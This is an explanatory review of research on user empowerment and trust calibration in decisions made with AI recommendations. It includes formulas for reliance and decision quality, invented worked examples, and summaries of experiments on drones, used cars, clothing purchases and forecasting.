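# Trust calibration and user empowerment: when feeling competent and in control improves decisions made with AI recommendations

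## Empowerment, trust and decision quality: the ideas and where they come from

An AI recommendation is an answer, choice or estimate that an AI system offers to a person who makes the final decision. People now get these recommendations about loans, job applicants, diagnoses and what to wear. User empowerment is the feeling of being competent and autonomous when making such a decision. Whether people who feel empowered also choose better may depend on their trust calibration, which is how closely their trust in the AI matches its reliability.

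A nurse whose patient's pulse has risen since noon is inclined to call the physician. An AI tool that reads the patient's chart rates the risk as low and lists the three readings behind its rating. After looking them over, she decides to wait an hour and feels surer of that decision than she would have alone. Her confidence may come from having watched the tool handle dozens of similar patients and learned that it does badly with people on drugs that slow the heart. If so, her confidence is some evidence that the rating is right, because she would have felt less sure about a patient on one of those drugs. But the list of readings may simply have given her a sense of having understood. In that case she will feel just as sure when the tool is wrong, and she may not be able to tell which kind of confidence she has.

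The hypothesis is that feeling empowered improves decisions made with AI recommendations when users' trust is well calibrated, and helps less or does harm when it is not.

### What it means to feel empowered

One source of the idea is self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in a 1985 book. In *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (2000), they postulated three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. Their paper *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020) describes autonomy as "a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions" and competence as a feeling of mastery, the sense that one can succeed and grow. Relatedness, a sense of belonging and connection, matters less when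 someone consults a tool alone.

People can feel autonomous in this sense even when there is only one thing to do, as long as they willingly accept its value. They may not feel autonomous when they have several options but want none of them, or feel subtly pressured toward one. Having a choice does help motivation on average, according to a 2008 meta-analysis that Ryan and Deci cite, but an "override" button doesn't guarantee that users feel in control.

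They also cite a 2006 classroom study by Reeve and Jang. Students reported less autonomous motivation when teachers told them the answers or used words like "should" and "have to", and more when teachers offered hints to students who were stuck. An AI recommendation is usually closer to an answer than to a hint, which is a reason to suspect that even good advice can reduce people's autonomy somewhat. However, the advisers in the classroom were human, and the study measured motivation.

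Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, tested the effects of restricting people's choices in an experiment with 274 participants. Each participant watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone in trouble, such as from a low battery or strong wind, and had to pick one of six actions to save it. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and grayed out the rest. The action that would save the drone always stayed selectable, so participants with a single option could not pick wrongly, and they made more accurate decisions than the others. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and the gap widened over the session.

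So the feeling of autonomy and the quality of decisions can move in opposite directions. But among participants who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous decided more accurately. This is a correlation, so feeling autonomous may sharpen attention, or people who find a task easy may feel more in control of it.

The word "empowerment" itself comes from management research. Thomas and Velthouse, in *Cognitive Elements of Empowerment* (1990), pointed out that to empower means to give power, and that power can mean authority, capacity or energy. They chose energy. Empowerment for them was intrinsic task motivation, the motivation that people draw from a task itself, and it rested on four judgments a worker makes about that task:

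- impact: whether one's behavior makes a difference to the task's purpose
- competence: whether one can perform the activities skillfully when one tries
- meaningfulness: whether the purpose matters by one's own standards
- choice: whether one's actions are self-determined, an element they took in part from Deci and Ryan

Gretchen Spreitzer, a management scholar, turned this into a questionnaire. In *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace* (1995), she tested it on two samples and found that four dimensions, which she called meaning, competence, self-determination and impact, contribute to one overall construct. The structure has held up fairly well elsewhere. Kraimer, Seibert and Liden (1999), in *Psychological empowerment as a multidimensional construct*, found the same four dimensions in the answers of 160 nurses, though in their data self-determination came before impact and seemed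 to contribute to it.

Researchers have mostly tied feeling empowered to benefits other than better decisions. In *Empowered to Lead*, Spreitzer, DeJanasz and Quinn (1997) surveyed 393 mid-level supervisors at a large American company and had their subordinates rate them, but did not check how often the supervisors were right. Subordinates rated supervisors who felt more empowered as more innovative, more inspiring and more willing to influence their own bosses.

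There is a deeper reason to be careful about applying the concept to AI advice. Thomas and Velthouse argued that people interpret ambiguous events in habitual styles, for instance by treating a setback as bad luck or as proof of incompetence. They said these styles should be judged by how well they keep a person motivated, and explicitly not by their accuracy. This makes sense for their purpose, because a worker who feels capable tries harder and gets better results, which helps make the belief true. But the nurse's confidence in herself or in the AI does not make the risk rating on her screen any more accurate.

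Feeling competent and in control is also different from having actual skill or authority. Spreitzer's undated overview, *Empowerment*, calls the sharing of formal power, information and rewards social-structural empowerment, and calls what employees experience psychological empowerment. Some employees received all of the first kind and still felt powerless, while others had none of it but felt and acted empowered. Similarly, a hospital can give every nurse the right to overrule the tool without making any of them feel able to do so. A nurse can also feel firmly in control of a decision that the tool has in effect made for her, or feel more competent after a month with the tool without having become any better at reading charts.

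User empowerment here means only felt competence and felt autonomy, the two elements that self-determination theory and the workplace concept share. This definition leaves out whether people care about the decisions they make, although on Spreitzer's account a person who has discretion over decisions but doesn't care about them will not feel empowered. There is no agreed definition of empowerment for AI-assisted decisions. Radboud University's *AI-enabled decision making and the experience of empowerment*, a project that began in July 2026, is meant to clarify the term, including the difference between an AI process that is "empowering" and a person who experiences "being empowered".

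### Trust, reliance and calibration

The other half of the hypothesis, trust calibration, comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing the benefit.

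In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures names that are still used. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it. For AI recommendations, over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right.

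Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They distinguish it from reliance, which is behavior, and link the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's self-confidence also affect reliance, apart from trust.

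In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict, with AI advice, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants' stated trust in the AI correlated only weakly with how they acted on its advice. A nurse's statement that she trusts the tool is therefore weak evidence of what she will do with its next rating.

Some researchers would distinguish trust from reliance differently. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, note that, strictly speaking, people rely on objects and trust only beings to which they ascribe intent, since only such beings can betray them. But users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and the survey uses Lee and See's definition of trust.

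Neither high nor low trust is good in itself. A controller is right to distrust an unreliable system, for example. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for Europe's air traffic control agency, distinguishes reliability, a property of the automation, from trust, a property of the human. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to Muir (1987) and describes it as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do.

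Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also describe two properties, resolution and specificity, that matter a great deal for single decisions. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how narrowly trust is targeted. It can be functional, when a person trusts one function of a system more than another, or temporal, when trust changes from moment to moment with the situation.

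Suppose the nurse's tool is right for 80 patients in 100, and she expects that rate. Her trust is perfectly calibrated overall. But if she trusts every rating equally, she cannot tell which 20 to reject. She can follow all of them and be wrong 20 times, or overrule some at random. To do better, she needs trust that varies with the patient, which is resolution and specificity. Trust calibration therefore has to mean that trust matches the tool's reliability both overall and case by case.

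Much of the older research concerns machines that act, rather than ones that only recommend. The review by Kelly and colleagues reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, from no assistance at level 1 to a computer that ignores the human at level 10. Recommendations fall around levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers a set of options, narrows them down or suggests one. The Royal Majesty's crew had to notice that something had gone wrong during hours when the system did not prompt them to act, whereas the nurse has a new decision to make with every patient. Lessons about inattention may therefore transfer less well to recommendations than lessons about misplaced trust.

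### What counts as a better decision

Decision quality is how good the final choice is by a stated standard. In the drone experiment, the standard was whether the chosen action saved the drone, and in the student study, it was whether the prediction matched what had happened to the student. Shopping choices have no correct answer to check against, so a researcher might count the products that buyers keep. Judging whether advice has helped also requires a comparison, and researchers use three.

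Comparing the human-AI team with the person alone shows whether the advice improved on unaided judgment. This comparison is the natural choice for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it is also the easiest to pass when the AI is strong, because a nurse could pass by following the tool blindly. Spillner and colleagues observe that teams sometimes beat unaided humans only because the AI is much more accurate than the humans.

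The comparison with the AI alone shows whether the person's involvement improved the decisions. Often it makes them worse, and Faas and colleagues cite several studies in which people and AI together did worse than the AI would have done by itself. One explanation is that users override correct outputs and accept incorrect ones.

The most demanding standard compares the joint score of the person and the AI with the better of their separate scores. In the student study, people in a pilot test were right about 70 percent of the time, and the experimenters set the AI to answer 11 of 15 cases correctly, or 73 percent. A person who reached 72 percent with that AI would have gained from its advice but still done worse than the AI alone. If a person scores 80 percent alone and the AI scores 60, a joint score of 75 beats the AI, but the advice has lowered the person's score by five points. Only a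 joint score above both shows that the person has combined the two sources of knowledge, by taking the AI's answer where it was stronger and keeping their own where it was not. That requires calibrated trust and an AI whose mistakes differ from the person's.

### Moderator or mediator

In the hypothesis, trust calibration is a moderator, which is easy to confuse with a mediator. A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect. Evening coffee keeps people awake by raising the caffeine in their blood, so blood caffeine is a mediator. A moderator changes the size of an effect or even reverses its direction. One person loses two hours of sleep after a cup of coffee and another loses none because they differ in how sensitive they are to caffeine, so sensitivity is a moderator.

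If calibration is a moderator, the nurse's existing ability to tell good ratings from bad ones determines whether her extra confidence helps or hurts. If it is a mediator, her confidence changes that ability. Feeling capable, she starts or stops checking the tool's ratings against her own reading of the chart, and her decisions change as a result. Both could be true, but they require different experiments. To test for mediation, a researcher can raise people's sense of empowerment and see whether their calibration changes and their decisions change with it. To test for moderation, a researcher has to vary empowerment and calibration separately, then compare decision quality across the combinations.

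Researchers on both empowerment and trust in automation tend to explain effects through mediators. Lee and See propose that a person's beliefs about automation affect trust, which then affects the intention to rely on it. Thomas and Velthouse report an experiment in which positive feedback raised motivation through the four task judgments. Otherwise, the two fields developed with little contact. Management researchers measured satisfaction, strain and leadership, but did not study workers who received advice from a machine that might be wrong. Automation researchers measured trust and reliance, and treated the operator's self-confidence as one of several influences.

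A literature search found no founding study that joined empowerment and trust calibration, and none that varied both and then measured decision quality. The two recent experiments each cover part of this. Faas and colleagues changed how autonomous people felt, but their AI never ruled out the right action, so participants had no bad advice to detect. Spillner and colleagues included wrong advice in four of fifteen cases and asked participants how well they thought they knew the subject, but did not try to change how capable they felt.

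## The moderation model in numbers

Even without a direct experiment, arithmetic can show what must be true for the hypothesis to hold. The simplest case is a decision with two possible answers, such as whether the nurse should call the physician now or wait an hour.

### Decision quality when user and AI disagree

If the nurse already plans to wait and the tool then rates the risk as low, her decision to wait doesn't show whether she relied on the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about measuring reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the human answer. The model below likewise covers only cases in which the user's first answer differs from the AI's.

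With two possible answers, either the user or the AI is right in every disagreement case, and never both. The quality of the final decisions then depends on three numbers:

- p: the share of disagreement cases in which the AI is right
- h: the rate at which the user accepts correct advice
- f: the rate at which the user accepts wrong advice

Decision quality, Q, is the share of disagreement cases that end in the right decision:

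Q = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The first term, p·h, covers cases where the AI is right and the user switches to its answer. The second, (1 − p)(1 − f), covers cases where the AI is wrong and the user keeps their first answer, which must then be right. The remaining cases, under-reliance and over-reliance, end in the wrong decision. The difference between the two acceptance rates, h − f, is the user's discrimination. A user who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has zero discrimination, no matter how much advice they accept.

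The formula needs adjusting for decisions with more than two options. A drone operator choosing among six actions could reject a bad recommendation and still lose the drone, so the second term would be smaller.

The AI's overall accuracy is different from p. Suppose the nurse's tool is right for 80 patients in 100, she is right for 70 on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool is right and she is wrong for 24 patients (0.8 × 0.3 × 100), while she is right and the tool is wrong for 14. They disagree about 38 patients, so p is 24/38, or 0.63. For a more experienced nurse who is right for 90 patients in 100, p would be only 0.31, and she should usually keep her own answer when the same tool contradicts her.

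*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but adds the cases where the person and the AI agree, assuming that people don't change their minds in those cases. The paper applies it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to fake videos. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21 percent of all cases and only the person in 13 percent, which makes p about 0.62. When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted 34 percent of its correct advice and 20 percent of its wrong advice. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but these averages give a Q of only about 0.52, compared with the 0.62 they would have scored by always taking the AI's answer.

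### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how empowerment could help some people and harm others. The AI is right in 70 percent of disagreement cases (p = 0.70), and feeling empowered makes people override its advice more often. Good discriminators can tell good advice from bad, at least to some extent, while poor discriminators cannot.

| Users | Empowered? | h | f | Q |
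|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor discriminators | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Poor discriminators | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good discriminators | No | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Good discriminators | Yes | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.835 |

Without empowerment, the poor discriminators score 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.62. Once they feel empowered, they accept only half of the advice, whether it is correct or wrong. In 100 disagreement cases, they reject nine more pieces of wrong advice but also 21 more pieces of correct advice, so they make 12 more mistakes.

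The good discriminators reject three to four more pieces of correct advice but also catch 12 more pieces of wrong advice, which raises their score by 8.5 points.

The good discriminators gain because they become more selective. Overriding advice more often would not have been enough. Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply to advice, uses separate measures for selectivity and for general readiness to accept advice of any quality. The first, d′, measures how well a person tells correct from wrong advice. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The second is called response bias. In the example, the good discriminators' d′ rises from about 1.0 to 1.9. If it had stayed at 1.0 and they had only become as ready to reject advice as to accept it, they would have accepted about 70 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of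 the wrong advice, and their score would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.70.

So the hypothesis holds in this form only if empowerment helps people use an ability they already have but do not fully use. This is plausible, since the nurse may recognize that a low rating is unreliable for a patient on heart-slowing drugs and still defer to the tool because overruling it does not feel like her place. The definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) allows for this, because it requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Feeling in control might help people act on the difference even if it does not help them recognize it. But if empowerment only makes people more inclined to reject advice, then at these values even those who are good at telling correct advice from incorrect will make worse decisions.

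### The same example as a regression

A researcher with data like these would fit a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several variables at once:

Q = b0 + b1·E + b2·C + b3·E·C

Here E is 1 for people who feel empowered and 0 for the others, and C is 1 for good discriminators and 0 for poor ones. C has to come from a test taken before the decisions being studied, because a score computed from those decisions would already contain part of the result.

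In the example, b0 is 0.62, the score of poor discriminators who do not feel empowered. The advantage of good discriminators in the same state, b2, is 0.13. The effect of empowerment on poor discriminators, b1, is −0.12. The last coefficient, b3, is 0.205, the difference between the effect of empowerment on good discriminators (+0.085) and its effect on poor ones (−0.12). The effect of empowerment is therefore

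b1 + b3·C

and moderation means that b3 is not zero. The hypothesis predicts a positive b3. It does not require b1 to be negative, since empowerment might help everyone somewhat and help good discriminators more.

In a population made up of the two groups, empowerment makes no difference on average when 0.12/0.205, or about 59 percent, of people are good discriminators. If C were a continuous score from 0 to 1 and the relationship were a straight line, empowerment would worsen decisions for people scoring below 0.59 and improve them for people scoring above it. Data from two groups cannot show whether the line is straight, so they don't establish 0.59 as a threshold for individuals.

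This matters when interpreting experiments that vary empowerment but do not measure calibration. With equal numbers of good and poor discriminators, the average effect would be a loss of less than two points. A researcher could easily conclude that empowerment does nothing, even though it made half of the participants lose 12 points and the other half gain 8.5.

### When overriding beats always following

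Someone who always follows the AI scores p in disagreement cases. Overriding some of its advice is worthwhile only if it leads to a higher score:

p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f) > p

Subtracting p·h from both sides gives

(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − h)

The left side is the wrong advice that the user rejects, and the right side is the correct advice that the user rejects, so more than half of the user's overrides must be right.

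People who accept correct and wrong advice at the same rate cannot meet this condition if p is above one half. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved the equivalent result for all decisions, including those on which person and AI agree. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, people who accept 70 percent of its recommendations at random can expect to be right 58 percent of the time. Their expected accuracy rises as they accept more recommendations, up to the AI's own 70 percent. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) similarly concluded that using a fallible algorithm as a decision aid is counterproductive unless certain conditions hold.

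In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7 percent of all trials and correct advice in 20.8 percent, so fewer than a third of their overrides were right.

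The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Consider a user who accepts 90 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice, which is good discrimination by the standards of these studies. When p is 0.70, this user scores 0.84, compared with 0.70 from always following the AI. When p is 0.95, the same user scores 0.89, which is worse than the 0.95 from always following. In 100 disagreement cases, the AI is then wrong in five and right in 95. The user catches three or four of the errors but rejects nine or ten pieces of correct advice. For this user, the two strategies are equally good when p is 0.875.

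Equivalently, (1 − f)/(1 − h) must exceed p/(1 − p), which means a user must be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. This threshold is 2.3 when p is 0.70, 9 when it is 0.90, 19 when it is 0.95 and 99 when it is 0.99.

Even users who discriminate well can therefore lose by feeling empowered. In general, when the two acceptance rates change, decision quality changes by

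p·(change in h) − (1 − p)·(change in f)

In the invented example, empowerment lowered h by 0.05 and f by 0.40 among good discriminators. They gained 8.5 points at p = 0.70, but would lose almost three points at p = 0.95. The gain becomes a loss when p rises above about 0.89. b1 and b3 therefore depend on the AI as well as on the people using it, and a result from an experiment with a mediocre system may not hold for a better one.

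Schoeffer and colleagues found a related limit. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, people who accept fewer than 40 percent of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to accept. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 80 percent.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue that whether people should eventually stop overriding AI altogether depends on the circumstances. In their model, a person and an AI each have partial information about an unknown quantity, and some of that information is the same. A person who combined both sets of information perfectly would always do better than the AI alone, by adding whatever the AI did not know. But the researchers assume that people treat the AI's signal as independent evidence and so count the shared information twice, an error called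 correlation neglect. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient looks pale, read an AI assessment based partly on the same pallor, and feel that she has two reasons for her diagnosis.

The size of the damage depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. Precision measures how closely information narrows down the answer, and in this example the person's information and the prior knowledge each have a precision of 1. By the formulas of Amin and colleagues, if the person already has about two-thirds of the AI's information, an AI with a precision below about 0.7 makes the person's decisions worse. Between 0.7 and 1.1, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Above 1.1, the AI does better by itself. With an overlap of 45 percent, the AI helps the person at any precision, and the two together do better than the AI alone until its precision reaches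 about 1.5.

In this model, a good enough AI always outperforms the person it assists, as long as people do not get better at using it. If they learned to separate what the AI adds from what they already knew, the threshold would rise.

An accurate AI also doesn't make p high for everyone. A specialist who is right 95 percent of the time and consults an equally accurate AI whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs has a p of 0.5. Any ability to discriminate between the AI's right and wrong recommendations is then better than always following them. The case for deferring is strongest when the AI is much more accurate than the person using it.

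### When empowerment makes people accept more

So far, empowerment has made people override more. It could also make them override less, which would be a problem for the hypothesis. For instance, an explanation might make the nurse feel that she understands the rating, so she accepts it more readily.

With different numbers, the invented example gives the opposite result. Poor discriminators who go from accepting half of all advice to accepting 80 percent improve their accuracy from 0.50 to 0.62, because most of the extra advice they accept is correct. Good discriminators who go from h = 0.85 and f = 0.20 to h = 0.90 and f = 0.60 fall from 0.835 to 0.75, because they now accept wrong advice that they used to reject. Empowerment then helps people with poor calibration and harms those with good calibration. Calibration still moderates the effect, but b3 is negative, the opposite of what the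 hypothesis predicts.

The reversal does not always occur. Good discriminators who had been rejecting too much correct advice would gain if they accepted more of it without also accepting more wrong advice. Poor discriminators would lose by accepting more advice if the AI were wrong in most of the cases where they disagreed with it. Still, whether empowerment raises or lowers acceptance matters as much as how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

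The used-car experiment shows how this can look in practice, although Mishra and colleagues varied what people saw and did not try to vary how empowered they felt. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict on each price. A second group also saw an explanation, plus separate verdicts and explanations based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. The second group accepted more of the correct advice (77.4 percent versus 67.8) and more of the wrong advice (64.6 percent versus 56.2). The formula for a change in quality gives 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or 5.1 points, which matches the difference in accuracy (66.9 percent versus 61.8). Discrimination was only slightly higher in the second group, at 12.8 points versus 11.6.

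The separate verdicts swayed people when the verdicts agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. Participants would have done even better, at 75 percent, by accepting every recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classifies this as compliance, even when the system is accurate and the results are good.

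A rise in decision quality is therefore poor evidence of calibration. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical interventions for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. At first, people accept half of its recommendations at random, and their decisions are 50 percent accurate. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60 percent. The first makes people accept only 30 percent of recommendations, all of them correct. The second makes them accept 90 percent, and the 10 percent they reject are all correct too. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would rate the two interventions as equally good.

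### The Augmented Behavioural Capacity model

The published model closest to this one comes from finance. In the preprint *The Augmented Behavioural Capacity (ABC) Model*, Gimmelberg and Ludviga (July 2026) consider private investors who use large language models to think through complicated trades. They propose that feeling more capable moves investors toward more complex or riskier choices, and that calibration determines whether this shift is healthy. Their model's three core parts are Capacity, Calibration and Choice.

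Capacity is how capable an investor feels with the chatbot's help. Gimmelberg and Ludviga measure it as Perceived Cognitive Assistance, which *Perceived Cognitive Assistance in LLM-Augmented Retail Trading* (2026) defines as a trader's feeling, at the moment of a trading decision, that their cognitive capability has expanded. Their nine-item questionnaire covers tasks such as structuring a decision, checking for errors and comparing scenarios. This comes close to felt competence but leaves out autonomy, so an investor could score highly and still feel that the chatbot was making the decisions.

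Calibration is whether the feeling has any basis. It is a set of five checks on the investor:

- objective understanding of the trade
- perceived understanding of it
- overprecision, or excessive certainty
- reliance on the chatbot and deference to it
- offloading, or leaving the thinking to the chatbot

This is much broader than h − f. An investor might follow only good suggestions and still fail the check on understanding. Gimmelberg and Ludviga treat calibration as a moderator but warn against adding the five checks into a single score, because some indicate good calibration and others bad, so they could cancel out.

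Choice measures what the investor then becomes willing to do, such as considering a strategy that combines several options contracts or taking on more risk. It does not measure how good the decision is.

Gimmelberg and Ludviga make two claims. Claim A is that using a language model may raise felt capacity, which may push choices toward complexity and risk. Claim B is that calibration separates "calibrated enhancement" from "behavioural distortion". Suppose two investors both come away from a chatbot feeling able to handle the same complex trade, but only one has checked the chatbot's figures and can explain what happens if the share price falls by a tenth. Under Claim B, only that investor's new confidence counts as enhancement.

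Claim B is somewhat ambiguous. In some places it is about how to interpret an investor's choice, and in others it is about whether calibration changes the choice. Calibration could affect the interpretation without changing the choice, because both investors might make the same trade when only one of them understands it. In that case, if the regression used the complexity of the chosen trade in place of Q, b3 would be zero. Gimmelberg and Ludviga say that finding the same pattern of choices regardless of calibration would weaken their model, so their model also predicts moderation in the statistical sense.

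They explicitly do not claim that language models improve investors' returns, and they write that Claim B "does not claim that enhancement produces better decisions". They leave the question of whether calibrated investors make better decisions to later tests. They also do not claim to have fully validated the causal chain from using a language model to feeling more capable to choosing differently. Perceived Cognitive Assistance does predict an interest in complex trades over and above older measures such as perceived usefulness, but they did not detect the whole chain in survey data. Claim B remains untested because researchers do not yet have a reliable set of the five checks for individual trading decisions.

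## What makes users feel empowered, and what that does to their decisions

Only experiments can show what makes people feel empowered and whether that feeling leads them to accept more advice or less. Researchers have tried giving people the final say, letting them edit the AI's answer, offering them more options, giving them settings to adjust and explaining the advice. Any of these can affect how empowered people feel, how much advice they accept and how well they decide, but a change in one of these outcomes is weak evidence of a change in the others.

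### The final say

An AI that only recommends leaves the decision to the person, but shopping assistants can do more than recommend. SKEMA's *Are we ready to let AI make purchasing decisions for us?* distinguishes AI that narrows the options, which can reduce shoppers' "choice autonomy", from AI that takes over the purchase.

NEOMA, a business school, describes experiments by Mariyani Ahmad Husairi and Patricia Rossi on how people feel about handing over the choice. In one, the products had about 20 characteristics, including texture, cooking time and nutritional value. Participants preferred the version that let them decide for themselves, even though it made the search more work. People were more willing to let AI help them choose running shoes. An article from the University at Buffalo (2026) suggests that people want the final say partly because even mundane purchases let them exercise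 choice and express judgment.

People who prefer to decide for themselves don't necessarily decide well. People have limited attention for comparing 20 characteristics, as NEOMA points out, and AI is very good at it. The participants who wanted the final say may have made worse choices by keeping it.

### Shopping for clothes with one's own phone

The best evidence that feeling autonomous can improve decisions comes from a clothing store with a touchscreen mirror that scanned customers and recommended items based on body shape, skin tone, size and seasonal trends. *Enhancing Consumer Decision-Making with AI* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one field experiment and five laboratory experiments on purchases of this kind.

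The researchers raised people's sense of autonomy mainly by letting them use the AI on their own smartphones instead of on a store device. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* describes a second method, using in-store messages that presented the AI as offering help, not taking over. Shoppers who saw these messages bought more and were more satisfied with their decisions. In the laboratory, people who felt more autonomous were more inclined to buy and more confident in their choices. The University of Miami's *AI meets its human match* reports that sales rose in the store and that customers returned a smaller share of their purchases. It calls the drop in returns significant but gives no figures for either change.

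The researchers attribute these gains to a weakness of AI recommendations that they call uniqueness neglect. The AI infers what usually suits people with a certain build and complexion, so it misses things only the shopper knows. The University of Miami gives the examples of a color that reminds someone of their grandmother and a smaller size bought by someone determined to lose weight. Shoppers who treat the mirror as an expert may ignore these things too. Those who feel in charge are more likely to ask themselves what they want, and Hou and colleagues found that people who felt more autonomous considered their own preferences more.

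Consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to research described in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). But this rate doesn't show whether they are rejecting the right products.

Higher sales alone would not show that shoppers were choosing better either, since they might just have become readier to buy whatever the mirror displayed. Higher sales with a lower return rate would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mirror recommends 100 garments, of which 40 suit the shoppers. Using the store's device, shoppers buy 20 of the suitable garments and 10 of the others, and they return those 10, a third of what they bought. If the autonomy of using their own phones only made them readier to buy, they might buy 22 suitable garments and 11 others, and would still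 return a third. If it also helped them choose better, they might buy 24 suitable garments and nine others. They would then buy more in total than with the store's device but return only 27 percent.

In that last case, the acceptance rate for good recommendations (h) rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the rate for bad ones (f) falls from 0.17 to 0.15, so discrimination rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Higher sales with a lower return rate always mean better discrimination if the recommendations stay equally good, shoppers already favor the garments that suit them, and they return exactly the ones that don't suit them.

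If those conditions held in the store, feeling autonomous made shoppers better at telling good recommendations from bad, which would make calibration a mediator. The experiments did not vary calibration, so they cannot show whether it is also a moderator.

Another possible explanation is that people keep a garment that doesn't suit them because they feel they chose it and don't want to admit a mistake. Using a phone also changes more than the sense of autonomy. Do and Nagendra (2023), in *How Smartphones Reshape Consumer Purchasing*, interviewed Camilla Eunyoung Song and Aner Sela, who had randomly assigned people to make choices on a smartphone or a PC. Those on phones more often chose unusual, self-expressive options, in categories ranging from candy bars to charities. Song and Sela think people see their phones as an extension of their private selves, so using one turns their attention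 inward.

Phones might therefore have helped the clothing shoppers think about their own tastes without making them feel more independent of the AI. Syracuse University says the laboratory experiments ruled out alternative explanations. The messages about the AI's role are also a useful check, because they did not depend on whose device the shopper used.

### Questions with one right answer

Shoppers know their own taste best. When they consider it, they add information the AI lacks about whether a purchase will suit them. In the model by Amin and colleagues, this would be a case of little overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows. When a question has one right answer, a person's opinion is only another estimate, and it may rest on the same facts as the AI's.

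Suppose the nurse notices that her patient looks gray, which the tool can't detect because it uses only the chart. Feeling entitled to use that observation could improve her decision, much as it did for the shoppers. But if her only reason for calling the physician is a pulse reading that the tool already used, the same feeling would lead her to give that reading too much weight.

The University of Miami suggests that the findings extend to any field where personal meaning shapes decisions, including health care. This is plausible for a patient deciding whether a longer life is worth a drug's side effects, but much less so for a radiologist deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumor.

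### Editing the AI's answer

Research on letting people modify an algorithm's output began with forecasting experiments in which participants had no private knowledge. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied how to get people to use imperfect algorithms that forecast better than they do. In their earlier work, people who saw an algorithm err tended to avoid it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

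In the first of three studies, 288 participants saw nine pieces of information about each of 20 real high school seniors and estimated how the students had ranked on a standardized math test. They could also use a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students. The model used only the same nine pieces of information, and participants learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy, and matching the model's average error would have earned them $2.

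The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- The first chose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own.
- The second had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- The third could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount if they chose it.
- The fourth saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked.

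Across the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The researchers measured decision quality against a known right answer, which was not possible in the clothing experiments.

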